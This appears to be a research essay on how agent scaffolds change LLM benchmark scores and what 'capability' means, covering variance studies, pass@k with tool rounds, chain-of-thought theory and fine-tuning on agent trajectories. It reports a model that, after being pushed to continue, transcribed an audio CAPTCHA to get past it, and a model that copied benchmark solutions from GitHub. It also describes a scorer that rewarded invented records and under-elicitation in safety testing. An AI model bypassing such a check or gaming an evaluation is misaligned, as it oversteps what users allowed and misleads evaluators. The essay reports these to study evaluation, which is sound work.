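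The scaffold affected token use more than scores. Kimi used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, with nearly the same accuracy.

### Prompts, tools and control

These comparisons swap whole scaffolds, so they can't separate the effect of a prompt's wording from the effects of tools, memory, or the rules for retrying and stopping. A few experiments changed less of the scaffold at a time.

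The smallest change is the stop-and-report instruction in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent must discover, it raised average scores by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points across four combinations of model and reasoning effort. When the agent stopped, a script resumed the conversation with a reminder of the goal but no advice about the game. The new version also used more tokens, so the agent may have scored higher partly because it worked longer.

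A scaffold written specifically for ARC-AGI-3 still did better than the general one. To find out why, the study had a script, instead of the model, decide when to restart a lost game. The script added no information, because the game's description already told the agent when to restart, but it closed 34% to 60% of the gap.

The rest of the gap may come from other features of the specialized scaffold, which organizes the work by level and attempt and instructs the agent to keep a written model of the game. Neither feature gives the agent new rules or solutions.

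Adding facts to a prompt may affect scores more than rewording it does. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) varied the model, the budget and the information available about the task. Information had the largest effect on all four tasks, much larger than the model's. But the results were noisy. About 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between runs of the same configuration.

Shorter tool lists helped Anthropic's models and can help others too. *The Open Agent Leaderboard*, a post by a team at IBM, reports that narrowing the list to relevant tools improved every model the team tested and made some failing configurations usable. Zhang and colleagues cite the software company Vercel, whose agent went from 80% to 100% on its tasks when the company cut its tools from 15 to two.

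Zhang and colleagues also built three scaffolds and tested them on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per task. The minimal scaffold never compresses its context or retries a failed call. The improved one does both and has shorter tool descriptions. The full one also checks each step, detects loops and can return to an earlier state. Scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
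|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Kimi gained most from the first upgrade, and GLM and GPT-5.4 from the second. Each upgrade changes several things at once, so the table can't show how much memory handling contributed.

A seemingly minor setting can determine whether a run succeeds. In *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), Kimi K3 had to move a text box in an image using the editing program GIMP. The model left out the command that closes GIMP, so the program stayed open and waited for input. The scaffold, PI, has no default time limit for shell commands, so the call never returned and the agent was still waiting when its 40 minutes ran out.

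In another scaffold, openJiuwen, the model made the same mistake, but this time the shell stopped waiting after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. The model identified the missing closing command, checked the image and finished in 11 minutes. Li and colleagues found the same general pattern when they examined 192 failures in matched runs. The models began 180 of the repairs or other responses themselves, and the outcome usually depended on whether the scaffold had returned an error they could use.

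Scaffolds also differ in how they handle faulty tool calls. OpenHands ends a run when the agent keeps repeating the same failing action. This ended 55 runs, 48 of them after Kimi repeatedly left a required argument out of an edit call. Kimi avoided the problem in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. The scaffold's effect on scores here depends on a weakness in the model's function calling, which a table of scores would not show.

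### Why the variance shares disagree

Several studies have tried to measure how much of the variation in scores comes from the model and how much comes from the scaffold, and their results differ widely.

Zhang and colleagues found that scaffolds produced 7.8 times as much variance as models in the three-by-three table above. Dan and colleagues found that the model explained 2.7% of the variance and the scaffold 0.3%. *General Agent Evaluation*, IBM's Exgentic study, tested five agent designs with each of five models on six benchmarks. Changing the design moved a single model's results by up to 12 points, but the choice of model dominated overall.

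A version of *General Agent Evaluation* with three models reports that the model's share of variance is 85 times that of the agent design. WisPaper (2026), a website that summarizes papers, gives the shares as 28.2% and 0.6%, a ratio of 47. Rounding can't explain the difference, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the model's share is much larger by either ratio.

Much of the disagreement comes from the researchers' choice of models. Zhang and colleagues picked three with similar scores on a coding leaderboard because their claim is only about models of comparable ability. The variance of each model's scores across scaffolds averaged 18.5, while the variance of each scaffold's scores across models averaged 2.4.

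If Kimi had scored 20 points lower in every scaffold, the variance across scaffolds would still be 18.5, because all of Kimi's scores would have dropped by the same amount. The variance across models would rise to about 104, which is 5.6 times the variance across scaffolds, although no scaffold would have become less useful.

The choice of scaffolds also affects the size of the gap. Including a minimal scaffold that never retries a failed call makes the others look good. Scores from three mature coding scaffolds, like those in Dan and colleagues' test, will naturally be closer together. Gaps widen further when the scaffolds provide different tools, as may have happened with Opus on GAIA.

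A factor's share of the variance also depends on what the total includes. Dan and colleagues divided up the variance in the outcomes of individual runs, each of which either solves its task or doesn't. The task accounted for 32% and variation between runs on the same task for 65%, which left about 3% for everything else.

On that scale, even a large effect can explain only a small share of the variance. If two scaffolds solve 60% and 40% of tasks, with equal numbers of runs, the average success rate is 50%, so the variance of a single outcome is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each scaffold is 0.1 from the average, so the variance between scaffolds is 0.1² = 0.01. The 20-point gap therefore explains 0.01 / 0.25 = 4% of the variance.

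Zhang and colleagues used average scores instead, which leaves out differences between tasks and most of the noise between runs. Applying their method to Dan and colleagues' table gives a variance across models about 4.6 times the variance across scaffolds. So even with the same calculation, the two studies disagree about whether the model or the scaffold matters more, but the scaffold no longer looks negligible.

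Averaging over benchmarks can hide scaffold effects too. If an agent design gains 12 points on customer service and loses 12 on coding, its average effect is zero. A study with six very different benchmarks can therefore find that agent design changes scores a lot in particular cases but explains a very small share of the variation overall.

Gundlach and colleagues used HAL's data on 18 models, controlled for cost, and reached the opposite conclusion from IBM's team. They first predicted each score from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost, which explained about 52% of the variance. Adding a separate term for each scaffold then improved the prediction more than adding one for each model.

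They converted each accuracy p to log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out scores near 0% or 100%, so going from 94% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%.

Holding price fixed means comparing value for money rather than accuracy alone. If better models tend to cost more, the price term already accounts for part of their advantage. A wasteful scaffold looks bad even if its accuracy is fine. Gundlach and colleagues found cases where one scaffold matched another's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

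They acknowledge that most of the scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, where the main comparison is with HAL's general-purpose scaffold. If that scaffold is poor, the specialized ones will look good by comparison. The specialized scaffolds may also be tuned to their benchmarks and do worse elsewhere.

### Whether stronger models gain less

A capable model might need less help from a scaffold because it can plan, recover from errors and build its own tools. Starace predicted this and found it at GAIA's easiest level. Excluding the crashed runs, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, the strongest Claude model tested. In Dan and colleagues' test, the weakest model was also the most sensitive to the choice of scaffold. Li and colleagues cite Harness-Bench, which found that weaker models are generally more sensitive.

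The pattern disappeared at GAIA's middle level, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, and Opus was the most sensitive of the three by a small margin. Li and colleagues tested newer models on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks. Among the four scaffolds that ran every model, Claude Opus 5's score varied by 27 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro's by only 6. DeepSeek never solved more than 10% of the tasks, so its score could not vary by more than 10 points.

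The same improvement in a scaffold can add many points or few, depending on the model's starting score. Suppose a better scaffold doubles a model's odds of success, where the odds are p / (1 − p). A model that solves 5% of tasks rises to 9.5%, one that solves 50% rises to 67%, and one that solves 95% rises to 97%. The gain in points is largest in the middle of the range. A strong model will then seem less sensitive to the scaffold on easy tasks and more sensitive on hard ones, as Opus did.

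This can't explain everything, because GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 are both strong, yet one lost 44 points in CORE-Agent and the other got a perfect score. Stronger models may also make better use of what a scaffold offers. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, working through seven tutorial mazes before the real one lowered GPT-5.5's scores. With GPT-5.6-sol, the tutorials helped at the lower level of reasoning effort and had small, mixed effects at the higher one.

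The evidence so far doesn't support a general rule that scaffolds have less effect as models improve. Gundlach and colleagues say future models may design tools as they need them, but expect scaffolds to stay as important as they are or become more so. Zhang and colleagues argue that a better model makes fewer mistakes but still needs a scaffold to detect the ones it makes. They note that the developers of Claude Code redesigned parts of it as models improved, rather than simply removing them.

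### Whether rankings survive a change of scaffold

The effect of a better scaffold differs widely between models on Terminal-Bench 4, so people can't rely on a leaderboard alone to choose a model. The table gives the percentage of 63 tasks that each model completed.

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 41.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60.3 | 54.0 |
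| GLM-5.3 | 41.3 | 42.9 | 31.8 | 41.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1 | 17.5 | 11.1 | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2 | 9.5 | 6.4 | 7.9 |

Claude is 8 points ahead of GPT in OpenHands and 30 points behind it in PI. Li and colleagues ran each task once, so luck plays a part. Claude's lead in OpenHands is five tasks, less than one standard error, and could easily disappear in a second run. The gap between the models shifts by 38 points from one scaffold to the other, or about three standard errors, which is much harder to explain by chance.

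Only the top three models change places between scaffolds. Kimi is fourth and DeepSeek last in all four. On GAIA, with crashed runs counted as wrong, the five models finish in the same order in every scaffold, except that Gemini overtakes GPT-5.5 in planner-then-executor. If crashed runs are left out, Opus also moves from third with ReAct to first with planner-actor-rater.

Reversals in the ranking of two models are weaker evidence when their scores are close. Zhang and colleagues compared three pairs of models across three pairs of scaffolds, and in six of the nine cases changing the scaffold reversed which model scored higher. But two of those six reversals depend on Kimi's half-point lead over GPT-5.4 in the improved scaffold, which is a difference of one run out of 200. A third depends on an equally small lead.

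Larger collections of results also disagree on whether changing the scaffold changes how agents rank. According to Starace, Ndzomga (2026) evaluated 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks and found that changing the scaffold made scores hard to predict but left the order of the agents stable. Gundlach and colleagues found substantial reordering on most of HAL's benchmarks, although the order on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, was largely the same with both scaffolds. The order is more likely to be stable when the models differ widely in ability, since a scaffold rarely lifts a weak model past a much stronger one.

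A model doesn't always score highest in its developer's own scaffold. Claude scored highest in Claude Code on two of Li and colleagues' three benchmarks, but it scored higher in OpenHands on Terminal-Bench 4. GPT never scored highest in OpenAI's Codex. Spending more didn't reliably raise scores either. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where its score was 8 points lower.

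These comparisons are imperfect because the scaffolds came with different tools and limits, and the researchers had to assemble the openJiuwen agent themselves from a general framework. Connection errors with the model's provider also cut off 25 of Kimi's 62 PI runs on Terminal-Bench 4, and the researchers counted those as failures.

### Scaffolds in safety testing

Companies and governments test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, before deciding how to release them. A poor scaffold can make a dangerous model look harmless. Starace, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little effort at elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. If a similar test had a danger threshold of 50%, the model would score below it with one scaffold and above it with the other.

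METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, treats its published results as reasonable lower bounds for this reason. A success shows that the agent can do the task, while a failure may only mean that nobody has found the right scaffold. But some of these bounds are closer to the agent's actual ability than others. Starace notes that METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two of its models and less on the rest. A trend drawn through such results partly reflects how much tuning each model received.

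A score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if its successes are real. While repairing their benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied the official solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. A scaffold with open internet access can therefore overstate a model's ability as well as reveal it.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest choosing the scaffold to suit the purpose of the test. To predict how a model will behave in a product, testers should use that product's scaffold. To find the most a model can do, they should try several scaffolds and take the best score. A second run on fresh tasks would show how much of that score was luck.

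Nadgir and colleagues calculate that choosing the best scaffold separately for each task would raise both GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5 to a perfect score on CORE-Bench v1.1. But the calculation allows each model at least three attempts per task and assumes that somebody knows which one succeeded, so the result is closer to pass@3 than to the score of any agent a person could use.

Scaffolds may matter less on tests of whether a model behaves safely than on tests of how much it can do. Starace reports that Gringras (2026), a study of six leading models with 62,808 observations, found that scaffolds had only small effects on measured safety when the test format stayed the same.

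Scaffolds that differ little on average can still differ greatly on a single task. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, GPT-6 Astra came to a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out automated programs. In all three scaffolds compared, it stopped and asked the user to complete the test. Two of the scaffolds ended the run there. The third, openJiuwen, automatically prompted the model twice to continue working. The model then installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the CAPTCHA and got past it. That run received full marks, and the other two received zero.

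## Whether a scaffold changes capability

GPT-6 Astra had the same weights in the run that got past the CAPTCHA as in the two that stopped at it. Whether the third scaffold gave it a new capability depends on what the word means. Researchers who write about tool use mean at least four different things by it:

- what the weights encode, which is the policy π, a fixed function from contexts to probabilities
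- what the model can solve at least once under fixed conditions, such as a given prompt, set of tools and limit on tool calls
- the best the model can do under any prompt
- what the whole system can do, including its tools and code

Suppose a model multiplies two four-digit numbers correctly 1% of the time when it has to answer at once, 60% of the time when a prompt tells it to write out the steps, and every time when it has a calculator. The model's weights are the same in all three cases. Even when it answers at once, it can solve the problem, though it may take a hundred attempts to see this. Its best accuracy with prompting alone is at least 60%, and the model and calculator together reach 100%. People can agree on these numbers and still disagree about whether the model's capability has changed.

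### Pass@k with a limit on tool rounds

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines precisely what a model can solve under fixed conditions. Its measure, PASS@(k,T), is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most T rounds of using a tool and seeing the result. With T = 0 the agent has no tools, and the measure is ordinary pass@k.

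To estimate it, the researchers run n attempts at a problem with a limit of T rounds and count the successes, c_T. Then

PASS@(k,T) = 1 − C(n − c_T, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all failures. With four attempts, one success and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs contain only failures, so PASS@(2,T) is 0.5.

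The capability boundary of a policy π at T rounds is the set of problems q that it can solve at least once, given unlimited attempts:

B_T(π) = { q : lim_{k→∞} PASS@(k,T)(q, π) > 0 }

The boundary therefore depends on both the model and the number of rounds. The prompt and the tools also have to stay fixed, though they don't appear in the notation.

Taken literally, the definition includes too much. A language model normally gives every token some probability, so it will eventually guess any short answer. Every question with a short answer is then inside the boundary, even without tools. In their experiments, Zhai and colleagues count a problem as solvable if at least one of 64 attempts succeeds.

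A prompt can easily move the practical boundary of what a model can solve. If it raises the chance of success per attempt from 0.1% to 5%, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts rises from 6% to 96%. By the literal definition, the problem was already inside the boundary, because the model's chance of solving it was above zero without the prompt.

### The case that ability is unchanged

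The simplest argument that a scaffold doesn't change a model's capability is that prompting doesn't change its weights. The model loses whatever a prompt adds once the prompt is deleted, but it would keep a skill learned in training.

Prompting also fails to help models that can't make tool calls. Vicuna and Alpaca didn't complete any instructions with either ReAct or tree search. If these methods created the ability to use tools, they should have helped the models with the least of that ability.

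*A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* and *ToolACE-DEV* both argue along these lines. Lu and colleagues, who built the phone-task benchmark ToolSandbox, go further. They gave every model the same short prompt because they consider gains from prompt engineering "orthogonal to the innate model capability" that a simple prompt brings out. On their view, a better prompt may raise a model's score, but the increase is unrelated to how capable the model is. As support, they note that switching to ReAct changed scores by less than a point and did not change the ranking of the four models.

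One alternative prompt and four models are weak evidence for a general rule. A more serious problem is that even the simple prompt guides the model. Its two sentences tell the model not to assume values for a function's arguments and to ask for clarification if a request is ambiguous. About a fifth of the benchmark's scenarios withhold a tool that the task needs, to test whether the model will make something up instead of reporting that it can't finish. The "innate" scores therefore include some help from the prompt in not making things up.

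A simple prompt can also hide ability. In some ToolSandbox tasks, the agent has to change a setting before another tool will work. GPT-4 scored 69.2 on these and the smaller GPT-3.5 scored 82.6, because GPT-4 tended to make both calls at once instead of waiting for the first to take effect. An instruction to make dependent calls one at a time might have fixed this, although Lu and colleagues didn't try one. If it had, the score of 69.2 would understate what GPT-4 could do.

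Failures that look like limits of the weights can also come from the scaffold. Command-R, an open model, scored 52.6 on tasks that needed a single call but only 3.1 on those that depended on a setting. Lu and colleagues explain that it could write calls but couldn't process their results. However, they knew of no template for presenting tool results to the released version of the model, so it may have lacked the right format rather than the skill. Hidden states can also provide evidence that the weights aren't the limit. In When2Tool, they predicted which tasks needed a tool even for Llama models that had stopped calling tools under one of the prompts.

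### A search that depends on an earlier search

Zhai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the nationality of a certain film's director. The agent has to search for the film, find the director's name in the result, and then search for that name. If the agent can search only once, it can't make the second query, and Zhai and colleagues argue that no amount of resampling can make up for this.

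If they are right, raising the number of rounds in the scaffold's code from one to two lets a model solve new problems with the same weights. The policy π does not change, but in the second round it receives an input that it never gets when there is only one.

They tested the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in a ReAct loop on questions of this type from HotpotQA. The model had one tool, which returned the best match from ten paragraphs, two of which contained the evidence. They also trained versions of the model, but the table gives the percentage of 100 questions solved by the original.

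| Searches allowed | One attempt | Four attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 30.7 | 49.2 | 67.0 |
| 2 | 34.1 | 50.9 | 76.0 |
| 3 | 35.9 | 51.4 | 76.0 |
| 5 | 36.3 | 53.5 | 77.0 |

The second search let the agent solve only nine more questions out of 100. Resampling with a single search solved 67 questions that were supposed to need two. Four attempts with one search each did better than one attempt with five searches.

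The argument leaves out several shortcuts. The model may know the director from training and search for the director's name straight away. With only ten paragraphs to choose from, a query about the film may return the one about the director. The agent can also guess the last step, since a question about nationality has few plausible answers.

The row for zero searches probably understates the model's ability. Zhai and colleagues also tested questions that compare two named things, where a guess should often be right. Without searches, the agent solved only 6% of these with 64 attempts, presumably because it was prompted to search and so wasn't giving answers.

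Allowing more rounds can also lower the success rate. On the comparison questions, success on a single attempt fell from 31.6% with two searches allowed to 18.6% with five. Zhai and colleagues prove that raising T never lowers PASS@(k,T), since the agent can leave the extra rounds unused, but their proof assumes that an attempt that succeeds within two rounds would go the same way under a higher limit. A real agent with searches left may keep searching when it should answer.

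### What tools add when guessing can't work

A model might guess the answer in the film example, so a cleaner test needs an answer that nobody could guess. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, construct such a test from a random oracle, an imaginary function H that returns m random bits for each input, and the same bits whenever that input is repeated. Real hash functions, which turn a file into a short scrambled code, come close to this.

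Suppose a problem can be solved only by finding H(x). A model with a tool for computing H writes the call and copies the result. Without the tool, the same model has to guess m bits, and it succeeds with probability 2^(−m). If y* is a complete correct trajectory, its probabilities without and with the tool, q and p, are related by

q(y*) = p(y*) · 2^(−m)

With m = 20 and p(y*) = 0.5, the model succeeds half the time with the tool and about once in two million attempts without it. Lin and Xu count a trajectory as reachable only if its probability is at least some threshold ε, which avoids the trouble with tiny probabilities. For a large enough m, the correct trajectory is reachable with the tool but not without it.

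This theorem applies directly to prompting because it assumes the same underlying model in both cases. It also assumes a problem whose answer the model can neither work out nor recall, and a tool that always returns the right output. Most importantly, the model has to call the tool, because if it never does, p(y*) is zero and the tool adds nothing.

Lin and Xu also argue that access to a tool never reduces what a model can do, since the model can ignore the tool and write what it would have written anyway. The old solutions do remain possible, but they can become too unlikely to meet the threshold. Suppose ε is 10% and a model solves a problem in plain text 12% of the time. If a tool list in the prompt leads it to make useless calls in half of its attempts, the probability of the plain-text solution drops to 6%, below the threshold.

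The random oracle is an extreme case, but Lin and Xu extend the reasoning informally to search. The less predictable a search result is, the less likely a model is to guess it. This fits the results on the film-type questions. If a nationality question had 16 equally likely answers, m would be 4, and 64 random guesses would include the right one 98% of the time.

By the paper's other theorem, for any limit on tokens, there is a problem large enough that a program for solving it fits within the limit but the same reasoning written out in words doesn't. For example, a Python loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens, while a model that reasoned through each check in words would need millions.

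This theorem assumes that the model must carry out the same algorithm in both cases, and that doing so in words means listing every step. But a model may know a shortcut, such as using n(n + 1)/2 to sum the numbers from 1 to 10 million instead of adding them one at a time. Lin and Xu would count that as a different strategy, so the theorem limits the strategies a model can carry out within its budget, but not necessarily the answers it can reach.

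Lin and Xu's experiments are weaker evidence about prompting than their theorems. With 256 attempts per problem, a version of Qwen3-8B that used Python solved 82.0% of 512 hard math problems, compared with 68.4% for a text-only version. But Lin and Xu had trained the Python version to use the tool, so the two versions differed in their weights as well as their tools.

### What written reasoning adds without a tool

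Tools bring in outside help. Written reasoning doesn't, but it too can let the same weights solve more problems.

Most current language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Suppose a model is given a list of instructions for rearranging five cups in a row and asked for their final order. The obvious way to find it is to follow the instructions one after another. A model that has to answer at once gets a single pass through its layers, however long the list is, but if it writes down the order after each instruction, it gets a new pass for every token, and each pass can build on what it wrote before.

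In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much chain of thought adds to what a transformer can compute on an input of length n.

| Tokens written before the answer | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a fixed number of parallel steps can solve |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
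| About n | Also every problem that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve in one reading of the input, including the cups |
| Any power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The limits in the table assume that the precision of the model's internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the length. The claim that a model can't solve the cups task without written steps also depends on a standard conjecture in complexity theory. The positive results assume an idealized transformer with a simplified form of attention and slightly modified normalization.

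These results also show only that some transformer, with weights chosen for the purpose, can solve these problems. They don't show that a particular trained model can, and prompting doesn't change that model's weights.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves limits that apply to every transformer of this kind, regardless of training. The paper defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth computation can reach. If a model's written reasoning is replaced with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler, the model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. For a version of the cups puzzle with 60 possible final orders, the ceiling on long lists is chance, or 1 in 60.

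As predicted, small transformers trained to write out the running result solved lists of every length tested, up to 128, and their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased what they had written. Larger reasoning models, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, lost 52 to 82 percentage points of accuracy on two sets of math problems when He and colleagues erased their reasoning. Shuffling the sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing them.

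The drop shows that the models relied on their reasoning for those math problems. Nobody knows the most they could do without it, so they may not have needed it. The theorem concerns what happens as inputs grow, so a large model may well solve a short puzzle in one pass.

This ceiling limits some scaffolds as well as some prompts. If a scaffold asks a model for an immediate one-token answer five times and takes a vote, the number of passes is still fixed, so the ceiling applies. A prompt that gets the model to work step by step can raise accuracy above the ceiling if the steps are useful.

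In the placebo test in ALFWorld, GPT models did about as well or better when their thoughts were a stock phrase. This result can be consistent with the need for useful steps, because the agents made dozens of moves, and each move and its result went into the context. The record of actions could carry forward the information that the thoughts didn't.

### Measuring a scaffold in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compare improvements of this kind with the effect of training a bigger model. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test and 50% with a new scaffold. If reaching 50% without the scaffold would take eight times the training compute, the gain is 8.

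Most of the techniques surveyed had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20. Gundlach and colleagues cite a gain of about 10 from the survey for LATS, a tree search method. By this measure, a scaffold can improve performance as much as a much larger training run would.

The survey by Davidson and colleagues covers tool use, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among solutions, and ways of generating data. Some of these involve fine-tuning, so the survey isn't limited to frozen models. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains without running new experiments, and their figures describe models from 2023 or earlier.

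The gain also depends heavily on the task. No amount of training would let a model guess the output of a random oracle, so a tool that computes it gives an infinite gain. On a task that doesn't need the tool, the gain is 1. A single figure therefore requires some notion of an average task. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* lists among its limitations that this notion is ill-defined. It also calls for experiments on how well different techniques combine, since two techniques that each give a gain of 5 may not give 25 together.

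A scaffold and extra training compute can lead to the same score without changing capability in the same way. Extra training compute usually improves a model on many tasks at once, and the improvement remains when the scaffold changes.

### A benchmark where the scaffold did the work

An agent can score highly because its scaffold leaves the model almost nothing to do. Zhang and colleagues found this when they audited the ComtradeBench benchmark. Its task is to fetch every page of trade records from a simulated online service, retry when the service fails, remove duplicates and rows of totals, and submit the cleaned records.

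On the published leaderboard, Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold made all the difficult decisions, including when to retry and which rows to remove, and the models mostly filled in blanks.

The scoring was also faulty because it checked the form of the submission and the agent's own report of its work, but never compared the records with the true ones. A set of invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set, and an empty file with a tidy report scored 0.648.

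Zhang and colleagues changed the scaffold and the scoring separately. In their scaffold, the model made the decisions and wrote out the final records. Their scoring program used F1 to compare the submission with the true records. They ran seven models five times each on a task with duplicate records.

When the scaffold made the decisions, all the models submitted identical files, so better scoring alone couldn't separate them. Every model got 0.987 when the scoring checked only form and 1.000 when it checked the records. The table shows the average scores of six of the models when they made the decisions themselves.

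| Model | Records checked | Only form checked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.000 | 0.902 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.000 | 0.781 |
| GPT-5 | 1.000 | 0.768 |
| GPT-4o | 0.400 | 0.614 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.000 | 0.523 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |

When only form was checked, Llama scored 0.523 for submissions that were entirely wrong. The scores reflected what each model had done only when both changes were made together.

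Over five tasks with ten runs each, the averages ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. Some of the differences came from how models handled errors. GPT-4o often asked for page 0, which was off by one. In 30 runs of the duplicates task, it succeeded in all 14 runs where it tried a different page number and failed in the 16 where it didn't.

The zeros are harder to interpret. Llama collected about 83% of the records when the scaffold wrote the final file, but submitted nothing usable when it had to write out the records itself. Its score of zero therefore depends on both the decisions the benchmark is meant to test and the ability to copy out a long list.

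From this audit, Zhang and colleagues derive a condition for treating a score as a measure of the model. Let D_claimed be the decisions that a test's designers claim to measure, and D_model the decisions that the scaffold leaves to the model. Then the test needs

D_claimed ⊆ D_model

so that every decision it claims to measure is the model's own. If the condition fails, the designers can either hand the decisions back to the model or present the score as a measure of the whole system.

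Even when the condition is met, the decision also has to vary and affect the result. In one version, the only important decision left to the models was whether to retry or skip after a fault. They never skipped in 120 runs, so the test couldn't detect any difference in how well they decided.

### Which version of the claim survives

If capability means what the weights encode, prompting doesn't change it. This is true by definition, so no experiment can test it. Someone who uses the word this way can accept all of Lin and Xu's theorems and still attribute the extra ability to the tool.

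The claim is also true by definition if capability means the best a model can do under any prompt, because a new prompt can bring the agent closer to that best but can't raise it. This definition needs some restrictions, because if the prompt can contain the answer, every model that can copy text can solve everything. A prompt that spells out a method is a less obvious case of the same problem. One reasonable rule is to fix the prompt and tools before anyone sees the test questions.

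If a model's innate capability is its best result over many prompts, each score is only a lower bound, because nobody can try every prompt. This definition is a problem for Lu and colleagues' view, since the result from one simple prompt could fall well short of the model's best.

The claim that a scaffold doesn't change capability mostly fails if capability means what a model can solve under fixed conditions, because a new scaffold changes those conditions. Allowing a second search let a model solve nine more questions out of 100, even after 64 attempts at each. Writing out the steps can let a model solve a long cups puzzle that the same weights couldn't solve in one pass. The claim holds only if a model counts as able to solve any problem it has a nonzero probability of solving. By that standard, even a lucky guess counts, and further training could hardly expand what the model can solve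 either.

A scaffold can change what the whole system can do. On the duplicates task in ComtradeBench, the system built around Llama scored 1.000 when the scaffold made the decisions and zero when Llama did. The model did less in the successful system than in the failed one, so an improvement in the system is not evidence that the model improved.

The other half of the claim, that success depends on how well the model already makes function calls, is more defensible. It is true whenever the model has to write the call, however capability is defined. A scaffold can remove this dependence by making the calls in its own code, as the ComtradeBench scaffold did for Llama. But the developer then has to know in advance which calls the task needs, and in that case a script may do just as well without the model.

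## What training changes that prompting does not

Training can change a model's function-calling skill, while a prompt can only use the skill already in the model's weights. The training data often come from a prompted model.

### Turning a prompt into training data

With the Oak demonstration in its prompt, a capable model books meeting rooms correctly, writing the day first and the length in minutes. A developer can build that habit into the weights as follows:

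1. Run the prompted model on a few hundred booking requests and save the trajectories.
2. Keep the ones that ended in the right booking.
3. Delete the demonstration from each, leaving the tool list, request, thoughts, calls and results.
4. Fine-tune a model, often a smaller one, to write those thoughts and calls.

Fine-tuning lowers the loss

L(θ) = −Σ_t M_t · log π_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where x_t is the t-th token of a trajectory, and M_t is 1 for tokens the model has to write and 0 for tokens that came from a tool. This mask keeps the model from learning to invent tool results. After training, it writes the day first with no demonstration in the context. The drawback comes when the office switches to month-first dates. Before, the developer could have edited one demonstration, but now the new instruction has to overcome a trained habit.

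In 2022, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM models on 3,000 ReAct trajectories that had ended in correct answers. On HotpotQA, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat all four basic prompting methods on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model beat all four on the 540-billion-parameter model.

Fine-tuning on plain answers or chains of thought worked much worse than fine-tuning on trajectories with searches. Yao and colleagues explain that a model learns from plain answers and chains of thought to memorize facts, some possibly invented, while it learns from trajectories with searches how to look facts up.

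Selecting training data by correct answers can still let bad examples through, though. Yao and colleagues found invented facts or reasoning in 6% of ReAct's correct answers. At that rate, about 180 of the 3,000 trajectories would have contained them. Li and colleagues warn against selecting data by reward alone for a different reason. In their CAPTCHA task, the only run with full marks was the one in which the model got past the test instead of leaving it to the user.

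### Five hundred trajectories from GPT-4

*FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with more models. It fine-tuned each model on 500 successful trajectories from GPT-4, which had answered HotpotQA questions using a Google search tool. The table gives the percentage of 500 test questions answered correctly.

| Model | Prompted with ReAct | Fine-tuned, no demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
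| Llama-2-7B | 14.8 | 26.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 21.2 | 34.4 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 22.2 | 27.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.4 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4 | 42.0 | not tested |

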